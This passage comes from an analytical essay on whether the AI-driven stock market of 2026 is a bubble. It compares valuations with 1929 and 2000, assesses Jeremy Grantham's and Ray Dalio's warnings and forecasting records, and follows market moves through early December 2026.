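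Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) in about two years. Prices for a given level of ability have kept falling since. When a price falls by 90%, customers must use ten times as much to keep revenue level. AI companies' revenue has grown, so increased use must have more than offset the lower prices, partly because customers moved to more capable models that do longer tasks. This is strong evidence that demand is real, but it doesn't show who will keep the profits. In one of Joshi's scenarios, intense competition makes prices collapse and ordinary consumers get nearly all the benefit, much as internet users gained from cheap cable after the companies that laid it went bankrupt.

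Most other businesses use AI, though perhaps not extensively. Fortune cites a McKinsey finding that 88% of companies regularly use AI, along with signs that employees' anxiety about it was slowing further adoption. Profits outside the AI industry had also grown. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs finding that the median S&P 500 company, excluding energy, earned 14% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before. AI infrastructure companies supplied about half of the index's profit growth that quarter. Rijo (2026), in *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays*, reported that Barclays expected AI to supply 75% of the index's profit growth in 2027. The whole market is therefore becoming more dependent on the profits that Berezin distrusts.

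By the autumn, investors seemed to share some of his doubts. Nvidia's shares had fallen 40% in a month by 20 November, three days after the company reported that its profit had doubled, according to Tangermann (2026) in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*. An earnings bubble would produce such a fall during record profits once people stopped believing in the earnings. But Nvidia also had its own troubles. Its founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive, and the American securities regulator was examining its accounting. That inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

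Berezin's argument is the best reason to doubt that large profits make the AI boom safe. It does not yet prove there is a bubble, because it holds only if customers' spending falls short of expectations, and until late 2026 that spending had mostly grown faster than sceptics predicted.

### What matches 1929, 2000 or neither

| | 1929 | 2000 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad share index over the previous five years | more than tripled | about tripled | up about 70% |
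| Price divided by that year's profits | about 19 | about 31 | about 21 |
| Analysts' forecast of long-term yearly profit growth | – | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| Investors' borrowing, relative to the value of shares | nearly 10% | about 1.6% | about 1.5% |
| Investors' borrowing, relative to yearly output | about 8% | about 2.8% | about 4.6% |
| The Fed's main rate | 6% | 6% | 3.5–3.75% |

Expectations in 2026 looked most like those of 2000. The growth forecasts in the table come from the market strategist Ed Yardeni. Lamont cited them in June as another similarity between 2026 and 1999, according to Fortune (2026). At 20.2% a year, profits would be two and a half times as large after five years. Forecasts were similar in 2000, but the S&P 500's reported profits halved in 2001 and by 2005 were only about 40% higher than in 2000.

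The way AI companies pay for each other's growth also recalls 2000, when equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to the telecommunications companies that bought their products. When those customers failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the sales. Analysts drew the same comparison when Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a major user of its chips (Tunguz, 2025). As in 2000, the weakest borrowers are the newer companies that build the network. Rijo reports that "neoclouds", the smaller firms that rent out AI chips, were already struggling to borrow in October. By the end of November, a fund that tracks them had lost about half its value in a few months (Berman, 2026).

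The biggest spenders on AI are much stronger than their counterparts in 2000. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, they have paid for most of the AI boom from their own cash flow, unlike the builders of earlier infrastructure. That difference was shrinking by August, when Lichtenberg reported that Google's spending had exceeded the cash it brought in for the first time. At the end of 2025, Bank of America listed smaller IPOs among the differences from the dot-com boom (Fortune, 2025), but SpaceX and Anthropic have since removed that difference.

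The closest match with 1929 is the moderate price of stocks relative to current profits. Leveraged funds are also popular, as investment trusts were then, and both let ordinary people take on leverage without arranging a loan. But relative to the value of shares, investors' direct borrowing in 1929 was about six times the 2026 level. The banking system is also no longer comparable. The government now insures most household deposits, and the Fed no longer has to defend a fixed price of gold, so the chain of events that Friedman and Schwartz describe would be much harder to repeat.

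The current market differs from both periods in two ways. Share prices have risen much less, at least for the market as a whole, so they would fall less if they returned to earlier levels. The government also has less room to respond. The federal budget was in surplus in both 1929 and 2000, but by Dalio's figures the government now spends $2 trillion a year more than it takes in. The Fed could not repeat its 2001 rate cuts without taking its main rate below zero, and high inflation would make even smaller cuts difficult.

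## Jeremy Grantham and others who warned or disagreed

Jeremy Grantham, whose claim of a record bubble Dalio endorsed on the podcast, relies on history even more than Dalio does. Grantham, a British investor who was 87 in June 2026, co-founded GMO in Boston in 1977 and is still its long-term strategist. On 25 June he told Bartlett's listeners, "This is, I think, the biggest investment bubble in American history," according to *Sell It All* by davemadvisors.

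Whether it is the biggest depends on the measure. On CNBC the next morning, Grantham compared the total value of American shares with the country's yearly output. That ratio had reached a record 235%, Cabili (2026) reported in *Jeremy Grantham warns the AI boom has pushed stocks*. But it exaggerates the change over time, because American companies now earn much more abroad than they once did. The CAPE was still below its 1999 peak, and in April Grantham himself had said that investors were less exuberant than in the dot-com boom, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Legendary investor says the AI boom masks a deeper crisis*.

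### A bubble within a bubble

Grantham thinks the AI boom interrupted the end of an older bubble. In late 2021 he saw the most speculative shares fall while the market as a whole kept rising, which is the sign of a market top that he trusts most. In an interview with Excess Returns, *Full Transcript*, he said that cheap and risky shares lost about 40% in 1929 before the October crash, while the main index gained more than 30%. He saw the same pattern in 1972 and 2000. He thinks it occurs because professional investors are afraid to leave a rising market, so when they get nervous they move into safer companies first.

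The expected fall began in January 2022. Grantham believes that if ChatGPT had not revived the market, the S&P 500 would have lost another 25% after October and the economy would have had a mild recession. Instead, new excitement built on top of a half-deflated bubble, creating what he calls a "bubble within a bubble".

AI more plausibly strengthened the stock market's recovery than started it. The S&P 500 reached its low on 12 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had regained 14% by the release, helped by news that inflation was slowing. The Nasdaq, where the big technology companies trade, kept falling until 28 December, which contradicts Grantham's claim to Fortune that those companies lifted the market "the day after Chat came out".

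Grantham also credits AI investment with preventing a recession in 2023. But Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $150 billion on capital projects that year, roughly the same as in 2022, and the economy grew by almost 3%. In an interview with the financial commentary service Breakingviews, which 金融界 published in Chinese as *GMO传奇大佬格兰桑犀利发问* (2026), Grantham called the spending of 2023 small compared with that of the next three years. American shares could be overpriced even if he is wrong about 2023. The claim matters mainly because he uses it to explain why his 2022 forecast failed.

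In the spring of 2026, Excess Returns asked Grantham whether his favourite sign had reappeared, and he answered "absolutely not". Yet in June he told Bartlett that the bubble would burst "Certainly within a few years — and possibly within days, weeks or months", according to Herald Business. SpaceX had listed between the two interviews. He called its claim to be pursuing a market worth a quarter of the world's output "the classic description of a market peak", as quoted in Miami Herald's *Wall Street veteran warns of epic stock market crash*. The episode's full title predicted a collapse within weeks, according to the listing for The Diary Of CEO's *Stock Market EMERGENCY* (2026), but his own range extended to a few years. Something closer to his sign had appeared by late November, when the fund that tracks neoclouds had lost about half its value while the S&P 500 was little changed since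 July.

### Seven monopolies and one prize

Grantham's most distinctive argument is that AI has set the Magnificent Seven against one another. For years, he says, each dominated its own field, such as online shopping for Amazon or electric cars for Tesla. A company without serious rivals can set its own prices, and American governments did little to stop these companies from growing. Now they all want to win in AI. "There can only be one," he said in MoneyWeek's *Jeremy Grantham*, and he expects a fight in which the companies make little money and their shares collapse. He asked Breakingviews when all the main players in a market had ever made huge profits at the same time.

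Suppose seven companies each spend $100 billion competing for a $400 billion prize that only one can win. Together they spend $700 billion and lose $300 billion. Each company would need better than a one-in-four chance of winning to expect a profit, and seven companies cannot all have that. They might still compete if they feared losing their existing businesses, which is how the BIS model explains the spending.

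Grantham's own account includes a counterexample. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all entered cloud computing and made a great deal of money. He says they avoided a price war because each understood that the others would also hold back, whereas in AI they boast about outspending one another. Nor are all seven companies in the same contest. Nvidia sells chips to the others and profits from their rivalry while it lasts. *Valuing AI*, Grantham's January 2026 paper with the financial historian Edward Chancellor, describes Apple as the one giant that is not very active in the race. Profit margins were at a record in the second quarter of 2026, so competition had not yet done the damage he expects. This is weak evidence against him because much of the spending will appear as a cost in company accounts only in later years.

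His other argument is about the companies that use AI. Decades ago GMO bought a room-sized computer, which gave it an advantage for two or three years, until its competitors bought computers too. After that a computer was a cost of doing business, and the industry's profit margins went back to normal. He expects the same to happen with AI, with customers getting most of the benefit.

Fortune (2026) gives the optimists' reply that two or three years of higher profits are worth a lot and shareholders can sell before they end. But the share price can rise by more than those profits are worth. A company that normally earns $5 a share and trades at 20 times its profits costs $100 a share. If AI doubles its profits for three years, shareholders gain at most an extra $15, so the share should cost no more than $115. If investors assume the higher profits will last and still pay 20 times, it will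 cost $200. Grantham calls this mistake double-counting, and shareholders can sell at that price only to buyers who are still making it.

### The railway comparison

Grantham considers only the railways and the internet comparable to AI. In Kiplinger's *Investor Jeremy Grantham on AI Stocks, Long-Term Opportunities*, he says the danger is that the technology's importance is so obvious that everybody invests in it at once.

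*Valuing AI* describes how this happened in Britain. The first railways, in the 1820s, had no competitors and made large profits. By the 1840s promoters were proposing hundreds of new lines, and railway investment peaked at around 7% of national income. Someone calculated at the time that the industry's revenue would have to grow at least fivefold within five years for the 8,000 miles of newly approved track to earn the expected 10%. Investors built the lines anyway, which left three routes between London and Peterborough. Railway shares lost more than 65% in the second half of the decade, but the trains kept running and made the country richer.

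AI spending is much smaller relative to the economy than railway spending was in Britain. Grantham told Excess Returns that AI spending was unprecedented as a share of output, even counting the railways, and the investment consultancy Meketa repeated the point in *What if AI Is Not a Bubble?* (2026), but Grantham's own paper contradicts this for Britain. It puts the largest AI spenders' investment at 1.3% of American output in 2025 and a projected 1.6% in 2026. Later estimates are still only about 2%. An AI chip lasts only a few years, though, while a railway line lasts for decades, so AI investors have much less time to get their money back.

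Chancellor's half of the paper lists ten features of past technology manias. In January, two were mostly missing: a rush of new companies onto the stock market and the final shakeout. SpaceX and Anthropic have since partly supplied the first. But easy money, another of the ten, fits less well now that interest rates have risen.

### How a return to trend gives a fall of 70%

GMO compares inflation-adjusted share prices with their long-term trend. Grantham says in Morningstar's *Jeremy Grantham* that the firm found 26 bubbles in major stock markets, and that prices fell all the way back to the earlier trend every time. Across all assets, the only exceptions it found were a few commodities, such as oil after 1970, and one or two developing countries, such as India.

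Grantham forecast that American shares would fall nearly 70% from their peak to their trend price, and specifically not 50%, according to Wallstreetcn's *传奇投资者：现在美股是史上最贵，最终跌幅会接近70%*. This implies that they cost more than three times their trend price, since a $100 share with a trend price of $30 would have to fall 70% to return to trend. IBTimes UK's *'Don't Own US Stocks'* (2026) also applied the figure to American shares in general, while the Miami Herald applied it only to the most expensive AI shares. The broader reading fits his method. A 70% fall from the S&P 500's level in late July would take it to about 2,200, slightly below its low in the pandemic crash of March 2020.

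The CAPE gives a less extreme result. Its average since 1880 is 17.6, and in July 2026 it stood at 40.9, so a return to that average would mean a 57% fall in share prices. To reach 70%, the ten-year average of profits would also have to drop by 30%. Since 1990 the CAPE has averaged roughly 27, and a return to that level would lower share prices by only 34%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the higher average of the past 35 years will persist.

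Grantham accepts that reversion to trend has worked less well since 2000 and mainly blames the growth of monopolies. When Excess Returns asked whether the average should rise, he said the return on capital had been stable for about 200 years and that only a permanent shortage of capital could raise it. That explains why competition should eventually reduce profits, but share prices also depend on the return investors demand. If investors permanently accept a lower return, perhaps because funds have become cheap and easy to buy, prices could stay above the old trend even with normal profits.

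Grantham's 26 cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because markets in different countries often rise and fall together, so the cases are not independent. His rule also doesn't specify how long a bubble takes to return to trend, and Japan's decline lasted most of two decades. Grantham himself says the American bubble of 2021 is the first that has not yet returned to trend.

### His record and what it cost

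Grantham's best forecasts were very good, but since 2022 he has repeatedly expected falls that did not come. The table in *Jeremy Grantham* uses his interviews with Excess Returns and Morningstar, the January paper, and reports from the time by Fortune (2022 and 2023) and The Master Investor Podcast.

| Date | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | Japanese shares are far too expensive | They rose from 45 to 65 times profits, then fell for years |
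| January 2000 | American shares will lose 1.9% a year after inflation for a decade | They lost 3.5% a year |
| July 2007 | At least one major bank will fail | Several failed or needed rescuing |
| March 2009 | Start buying shares again | The S&P 500 has risen more than tenfold |
| January 2022 | The American bubble is about to end | The S&P 500 fell 25%, then set a new record two years later |
| July 2022 | The S&P 500 may spend months below 3,000 | Its lowest close was 3,577 |
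| July 2023 | The bubble will lose air and a recession will come within "a year or two" | The S&P 500 rose about 40% in two years, without a recession |
| July 2025 | The top is near | The S&P 500 rose 17% in about a year |

He had one more success in August 2022, when he called that summer's recovery a typical pause in the collapse of a "superbubble", according to Fortune (2022). The S&P 500 fell about another 10% over the next six weeks. But Nvidia, which was worth $4 trillion when he warned about it in July 2025, later became the first company worth $5 trillion, as Meketa notes.

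Grantham says people confuse his long-term warnings with his urgent ones. He has called American shares overpriced for most of the past 25 years, by which he means only that they will probably do poorly over a decade. He says he has told investors to get out immediately only twice, in July 2008 and January 2022. The distinction is fair, but several of his forecasts since 2022 did include dates or price levels. An investor who sold American shares in January 2022 and never bought back had missed a gain of more than 50% by July 2026, before dividends. Prices would have to fall by more than a third for that investor to catch up, though a 70% fall would leave them far ahead.

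Clients of Grantham's firm, GMO, have missed out on gains when its forecasts were correct but early. In the late 1980s GMO sold all its Japanese shares when Japan made up 45% of its benchmark index, and its foreign funds fell behind by ten percentage points a year for three years. No client left, because foreign shares were doing so well that the funds still made good money. In the dot-com boom GMO lagged by 6 to 6.5 points a year for two and a half years and lost about half its business. The money it managed shrank from $30 billion to $20 billion, while successful competitors grew to $50 billion or more.

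GMO then made money while the market halved, but none of the clients who had left came back. They had earned less during the boom because of GMO's caution, then missed its gains in the crash. Near the market's peak, one committee moved half of its endowment from GMO to a manager of growth stocks. Within 21 months, Grantham says, that half was worth half as much as the part GMO still managed.

New clients helped raise GMO's assets to $165 billion in the four years after the 2002 low. By June 2026 it managed a little over $78 billion, according to Kiplinger, even though the S&P 500 was at nearly five times its 2007 peak. Grantham's pessimism cannot explain all of that decline, but a firm that prefers cheap shares was bound to struggle to keep clients during such a long boom in expensive ones.

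His recent advice has paid better than his crash forecasts. In early 2025 he said that shares outside the United States were cheap. Kiplinger quotes him as saying that emerging markets, Japan and cheaper international shares later gained 45% to 50% in 12 months, compared with 17% for the S&P 500.

### Valuation or the need for cash

Grantham and Dalio both think AI is important and that competition drives companies to overspend on it, but they disagree about why prices fall. Asked what would end the boom, Grantham told Kiplinger, "Who knows?" He thinks a small disappointment is enough to end it once prices are high. He and his GMO colleague Ben Inker used data back to 1925 to build a model of how much investors pay for each dollar of profit. The main factors in the model are profit margins and inflation, followed by the stability of economic growth. Grantham thinks investors assume that current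 conditions will continue, so shares stay expensive until those conditions get worse.

In Dalio's theory, a crash can come while profits are still rising, if enough owners need cash. Grantham's theory predicts how far prices should fall, which Dalio's doesn't, but it lacks Dalio's triggers. The drop in AI shares on 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's revenue, fits Grantham's theory better. Chancellor is closer to Dalio. In his half of *Valuing AI*, he treats easy credit as a condition for a mania and says that bubbles often collapse after interest rates rise.

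Grantham and Dalio also give different advice. Grantham told Bartlett's listeners to put 60% of their money into shares outside the United States, up to 10% into precious metals and the rest into bonds yielding 4.5% to 5%, according to davemadvisors. Dalio warned the same audience against trying to time the market, which is hard to reconcile with selling every American share at once. Grantham's plan offers less protection than it may seem to, because foreign shares lost roughly half their value in the dot-com crash. He expects bitcoin to go to zero, while Dalio keeps about 1% of his portfolio in it.

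### Official warnings and Bridgewater

Official bodies worry more about losses spreading to banks and other lenders than about shareholders' losses themselves. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market fall had increased, and that some measures of share prices were close to their dot-com peak. In December it also warned about debt, saying that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years and that the industry expected to raise about half of that from outside, mostly by borrowing.

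Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, was less alarmed. He said in October 2025 that a crash like the one in 2000 was possible but unlikely to bring down the financial system, because AI companies were paying for most of their investment with their own cash. His argument has since weakened, as the companies' spending has outgrown their cash flow.

Greg Jensen, one of the chief investment officers at Dalio's old firm, Bridgewater, also warned about outside money. He wrote in December 2025 that technology companies' growing reliance on it was dangerous and that there was a reasonable chance of a bubble soon. Dalio had told CNBC only weeks earlier that a bubble definitely existed already.

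### The case against a bubble

Most of those who deny a bubble point to profits. The Miami Herald reported in June that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, sees real profitability, careful investment and broad use of AI, in contrast to the speculation of the dot-com boom. It also cited Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor as Fed chair, who said that today's leading companies "actually have earnings". This is a good argument against the claim that AI companies resemble the worst internet start-ups, but it doesn't answer Berezin's view that the profits are temporary. BlackRock's description of the investment as careful has also become harder to defend now that Google has spent more than it brings in.

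Morgan Stanley expected AI's productivity gains to spread from the largest technology companies to the rest of the economy, according to the same report. If they do, profits could keep growing even after the construction boom slows. The median company's profits rose 14% in the second quarter of 2026, which supports this view, though the figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI.

Goldman Sachs estimated that the world would invest $7.6 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2026 to 2031, and treated the boom as a long construction cycle. But a spending estimate doesn't show whether the investment will be profitable, and *Valuing AI* cites a similar forecast, McKinsey's $5 trillion by 2030, as evidence of a bubble. Grantham would discount Goldman's view, since he says big banks never tell clients to leave a rising market because it would be bad for business. But Goldman's Peter Oppenheimer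 came fairly close to doing so in August, when he raised the possibility of an earnings bubble. Grantham also has interests of his own, since GMO sells funds that own cheaper foreign shares and he had a memoir to promote in 2026.

The Scottish investment firm Baillie Gifford, which specialises in fast-growing companies, denied that AI shares had the features of a classic bubble in *Don’t burn your boats* (2026). It argued that supposedly safe shares might be more overpriced, and it preferred companies that supply something scarce to the AI industry. Such companies earn large profits while the scarcity lasts, but a shortage can quickly turn into a glut, as has happened with memory chips.

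Dan Ives, a technology analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought the boom was far from over. In 2025 he repeatedly compared it with 1996 rather than 1999. If he is right, sceptics might still have been wrong to sell, even if the market eventually crashes. The S&P 500's lowest close after the dot-com boom, about 777, was higher than its level at the end of 1996, about 741.

Dubach's *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year* describes two investment firms that reached almost opposite conclusions in January 2026. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, argued that growing revenue and heavy use of AI chips justified the prices. AQR, which relies on statistical models, expected modest returns from American shares and better returns from shares in other developed countries.

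AQR's forecast could come true without a crash. If the CAPE fell from 41 to 27 over ten years, that alone would reduce share prices by about 4% a year. With average profits growing by 5% a year and dividends of a little over 1%, shareholders would still earn about 2% a year before inflation. They would earn less than bondholders, but the decade would not look like a burst bubble.

Ricardo Caballero, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks excessive optimism could be useful to the economy. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) presents his model, in which an economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital, meaning machines and other productive equipment. If investors price shares correctly, the economy stays at the low level. Temporary optimism raises share prices, which funds more investment. If the optimism lasts until the economy has enough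 capital, share prices can fall without the economy losing that capital, and workers end up with higher wages. If the optimism ends too early, the economy returns to the low level.

In this model, people who buy shares at the peak can lose money even when the country gains, much as happened with the railways. The happy outcome is harder to reach with AI, because the optimism would have to last until AI revenue could cover the cost of replacing its short-lived chips.

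## What bubble warnings predict, and what happened after August 2026

A bubble warning can mean that prices are high, that returns over the next decade or so will be low, or that a crash is near. These claims need different evidence, though news reports often treat them as one. Prices can stay high for years before they fall, and returns can be poor for a decade without a crash.

Dalio says that prices are high and that long-run returns will be low, but he has mostly declined to say when a crash will come. In his 2021 essay for Bridgewater, he called the bubble gauge "a pretty good predictor of relative performance" over three to five years. That helps an investor choose between shares, but not decide whether to own shares. He wrote that investors need other indicators for timing, but he did not name them.

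"Don't sell just because there's a bubble," Dalio told CNBC in the November 2025 interview in which he predicted a decade of very low returns, as Pringle reported. He saw nothing about to burst the bubble. Tight monetary policy usually does that, he said, but "we're not going to have that now". That held for ten months, until the Fed raised its main rate in September 2026. In October he said the market was close to the point at which rising rates burst a bubble, which is the nearest he has come in this boom to predicting an imminent crash.

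### Dalio's forecasting record

Dalio's worst forecast, of a depression in the early 1980s, was much bolder. In his 2017 book *Principles*, he says he expected it because American banks had lent more to developing countries than those countries could repay. Mexico defaulted in August 1982, which seemed to prove him right, and he repeated the forecast to Congress and on television. But American shares reached their low that month, and a year later the S&P 500 had risen by more than half. Bridgewater lost so much money that he had to let all his employees go and borrow $4,000 from his father. He was right about the bad debts but underestimated what the Federal Reserve could do about them, and his argument about wealth and money has the same weakness.

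He did far better in 2007. According to John Cassidy's 2011 profile in The New Yorker, he predicted that year that the boom in housing and lending would end badly, and later warned the Bush administration that many of the world's largest banks were close to insolvency. He was right about the problem and roughly right about its timing. But this was a forecast about debt, made when American shares were moderately priced relative to expected profits, so it is only indirect evidence that he can recognise a bubble in shares.

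Dalio's bubble gauge has a short record. He wrote in 2024 that he had set out his definition of a bubble about ten years earlier, long after the two bubbles the gauge identifies in American shares. Its readings of 100 for 1929 and 2000 show that it fits past data, but only readings published after he set out the definition can show whether it predicts anything.

In February 2021, when the gauge stood at the 77th percentile, the S&P 500 was at about 3,900. It rose by almost a quarter to January 2022 and then fell to 3,577 that October, 8% below its level at the time of the reading. By the day of the podcast it had nearly doubled. The reading was therefore a poor reason to leave the market, though a good one to avoid certain shares. Dalio did not publish a list of the companies he considered in a bubble, but he said emerging technology companies stood out. The ARK Innovation fund, which owned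 many of the best-known ones, lost about two-thirds of its value over the next three years, while the S&P 500 gained about 30%. This is the kind of result he said the gauge could predict, though it is a single case.

The reassuring reading of February 2024 also turned out well. The S&P 500 had risen 46% by the day of the podcast, and Nvidia's value had roughly tripled by October 2026.

Dalio's explicit forecast about interest rates did not come true. In September 2022 he wrote on LinkedIn that if rates rose to about 4.5%, share prices would fall by about 20% through discounting alone, and perhaps another 10% from falling incomes. The Fed raised rates past 5%. The S&P 500 fell by 9% over the month after his post, but by the end of July 2023 it was 17% higher than when he wrote. The 2022 forecast is the closest precedent for his October 2026 warning because it involved the same trigger.

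### How often big price rises end in a crash

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), the economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You responded to Fama's demand for proof that anyone can predict a bubble's end. They searched American data from 1926 to 2014 and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40, prices then crashed, which they defined as a fall of 40% or more within the next two years.

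The risk of a crash grew with the size of the rise. About a fifth of industries crashed after beating the market by 50 percentage points, just over half (21 of 40) after beating it by 100, and about four-fifths after beating it by 150. Average returns after the 40 run-ups were still close to the market's, because many of the industries that did not crash kept rising. Even in the 21 that crashed, prices rose by about another 30% on average before peaking around six months later. Fama was therefore right that a steep rise does not predict low average returns, but it does predict a much higher risk of a crash. Greenwood and his colleagues improved their forecasts by also looking at other features of a boom, including volatile prices and heavy share issuance. However, several of their 40 cases belong to the same few market-wide booms, so they are not 40 independent tests.

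Nvidia gives a rough idea of where AI shares stood on this scale. Its value was approaching $6 trillion on 6 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). That was almost double its value two years earlier, while the S&P 500 had gained about 36%, so Nvidia had beaten the index by nearly 60 percentage points. For a whole industry, a lead that large would suggest a crash risk somewhat above a fifth. Shares in some memory-chip makers had risen much faster and would have been at greater risk.

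Booms in whole national markets are a weaker sign of a coming crash. William Goetzmann, a financial historian at Yale, studied share markets around the world since the start of the twentieth century. He reported in 2015 that a boom made a crash only slightly more likely, and that markets that had doubled went on to lose those gains in about 10% of cases. The historical record therefore supports a warning about the most fashionable AI shares more than one about the American market as a whole.

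### High prices and the next ten years

The claim that high stock prices lead to poor returns over the following decade has better support, though the evidence is weaker than it looks in charts. Since 1881, ten-year periods that began with a high cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) have had lower returns on average, and the starting ratio accounts for roughly a third of the variation in ten-year returns.

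In early 1997, when the CAPE was about 28, John Campbell and Robert Shiller used this relationship to forecast returns close to zero after inflation over the next decade, but shareholders earned nearly 6% a year. Investors who started in early 2000 lost about 3% a year over ten years, so the same forecast would have been more accurate three years later.

A chart of monthly data since 1881 can show about 1,600 ten-year periods, but the record contains only 14 decades that do not overlap. The decade that began in January 1990 and the one that began in February 1990 have 119 of their 120 months in common, so the second adds almost nothing to the first. In 2008 the finance professors Jacob Boudoukh, Matthew Richardson and Robert Whitelaw showed that when periods overlap, a ratio with no power to predict returns will often seem to predict them better as the period gets longer.

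There are few past examples of markets this expensive. Before 2017, the CAPE had been above 30 only in 1929 and around the dot-com boom, the two episodes Dalio relies on, and above 40 only in the dot-com boom. In July 2026 it was about 41. High CAPEs tend to precede low returns, but the most recent complete decade went against that pattern. In July 2016 the CAPE was about 27, well above its long-run average, and over the next ten years the S&P 500 gained more than 9% a year after inflation, before dividends. Low returns are still more likely from a CAPE of about 41, because today's buyers get less profit for each dollar they invest, but the range of plausible outcomes is very wide.

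### The cost of leaving two years early

Suppose an investor sold $100 of Nasdaq shares at the end of 1997 for fear of a bubble and put the money in an account that paid 5% a year. Two years later the account held $110. The Nasdaq rose by 40% in 1998 and, as Pringle notes, by 86% in 1999, so the shares would by then have been worth

$100 × 1.40 × 1.86 = $260

For the sale to break even at that point, the index had to fall by 1 − 110/260, or 58%. It fell that far because the dot-com crash was one of the worst in American history. By April 2001 the investor could have bought back more shares than they had sold, and at the bottom in October 2002 the account held about $126, while the original shares were worth $71.

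This investor was right about the bubble, sold two years too soon and still came out ahead, but first had to watch other people's money grow to two and a half times its original value. If the shares had then fallen only 25%, as they did in 2022, they would still have been worth $195. The investor also had to decide to buy again during a crash, when most commentary was gloomy. Dalio's advice not to sell just because there is a bubble makes sense for anyone who could not do all of this.

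### Share prices from the podcast to early December

The podcast came out on 30 July, an exceptional day for AI shares. Microsoft rose by more than 15%, the largest one-day gain in market value by any company to date, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks advance as tech shares rebound* (2026).

| Closing level in 2026 | S&P 500 | Change since 30 July | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 7,438 | – | 25,122 |
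| 6 October (S&P 500 record) | 7,819 | +5.1% | 27,600 |
| 13 November | 7,562 | +1.7% | 25,136 |
| 20 November | about 6,910 | −7.1% | – |
| 27 November | 7,297 | −1.9% | 24,130 |
| 4 December | 7,297 | −1.9% | 24,187 |

The levels for 13 November come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). The S&P 500's level on 20 November is an estimate from its percentage changes on that day and over the following week.

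Dalio spoke of a bubble with "devastating effects on many people" in a September video for the World Economic Forum, two weeks before the October record. He added that most people were not benefiting adequately from the new technologies, Pringle reported.

The record came as AI companies reported strong demand and oil prices steadied, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). Dalio issued several warnings that week. On 7 October the German report *Wall Street feiert noch* (2026) ("Wall Street is still celebrating") covered his argument about the need for cash. The next day he warned that shares could come under growing pressure even while profits kept rising, according to *Investor warnt* (2026) ("Investor warns"). *Ray Dalio Warns Stocks Are Running Out of Room for Error* (Duprey, 2026) linked the warning to rising bond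 yields and to AI companies spending cash faster than they generated it.

The S&P 500 lost almost 12% in the six and a half weeks after this warning, but Dalio had already been comparing the market with the years before 1929 and 2000 for a full year. Somebody who repeats a warning that often is likely to repeat it near a peak, so the timing is less impressive than it looks.

Most of the loss came in the week to 20 November. That Friday the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, according to the Associated Press's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). It was the seventh losing day in a row, the longest run since early 2020. The Nasdaq dropped 5.28% and Nvidia 14%, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Three other chipmakers, Micron, Broadcom and AMD, lost roughly 12% to 14%, according to Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*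 (2026).

ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) lists several reasons investors had to sell, including doubts about AI profits, the industry's growing need to borrow and the prospect of another Fed rate rise. It also mentions Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and the midterm elections, in which Democrats won after promising to restrict the industry. The new Democratic governors of Texas and Georgia had vowed to stop data centre construction. Dalio would say that a market full of borrowed money reacts more violently to such news, but his theory has little to do with an election or one executive's departure.

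### Whether his triggers caused the November fall

Long-term interest rates do not fit the simplest version of his account. When the S&P 500 set its record, the ten-year Treasury yield was about 5.28%, and the 30-year yield was close to levels last seen in 2002. By 25 November the ten-year yield had fallen to 4.85%. So shares rose while yields were near their highest and fell as yields eased. The high rates of early October may have hurt share prices after a delay, but if the theory allows for such a delay, almost any fall in the following year would fit it.

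The cost of borrowing for riskier AI companies is better evidence for Dalio's warning. Lichtenberg reported that SpaceX had to offer a yield of 8.3% to sell $32 billion of debt, which one analyst took as a sign that weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave were finding it harder to raise money. Share issuance is also consistent with the warning, since Anthropic sold its $81 billion of shares two days before the worst day of the fall. But by early afternoon on 20 November Nvidia was heading for its ninth loss in ten trading days, according to Associated Press' *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026), so its decline had begun more than a week before Anthropic's sale.

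There were also signs that investors who had borrowed were selling. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) quotes Andrew Slimmon, a fund manager at Morgan Stanley, as saying that a lot of "fast money" had cut its borrowing in technology shares. He did not say how much of this selling was forced by lenders. A strategist at BNP Paribas called it "panic selling", which means selling out of fear, not necessarily out of a need for cash.

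Prices then recovered quickly, which is expected after forced selling but also common after a scare. The S&P 500 gained 5.6% in the week to 27 November, its best week since April 2025, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang. Anthropic's shares, which had reached $115 on their first day of trading, fell briefly below the IPO price of $83 and ended that week at $91.88.

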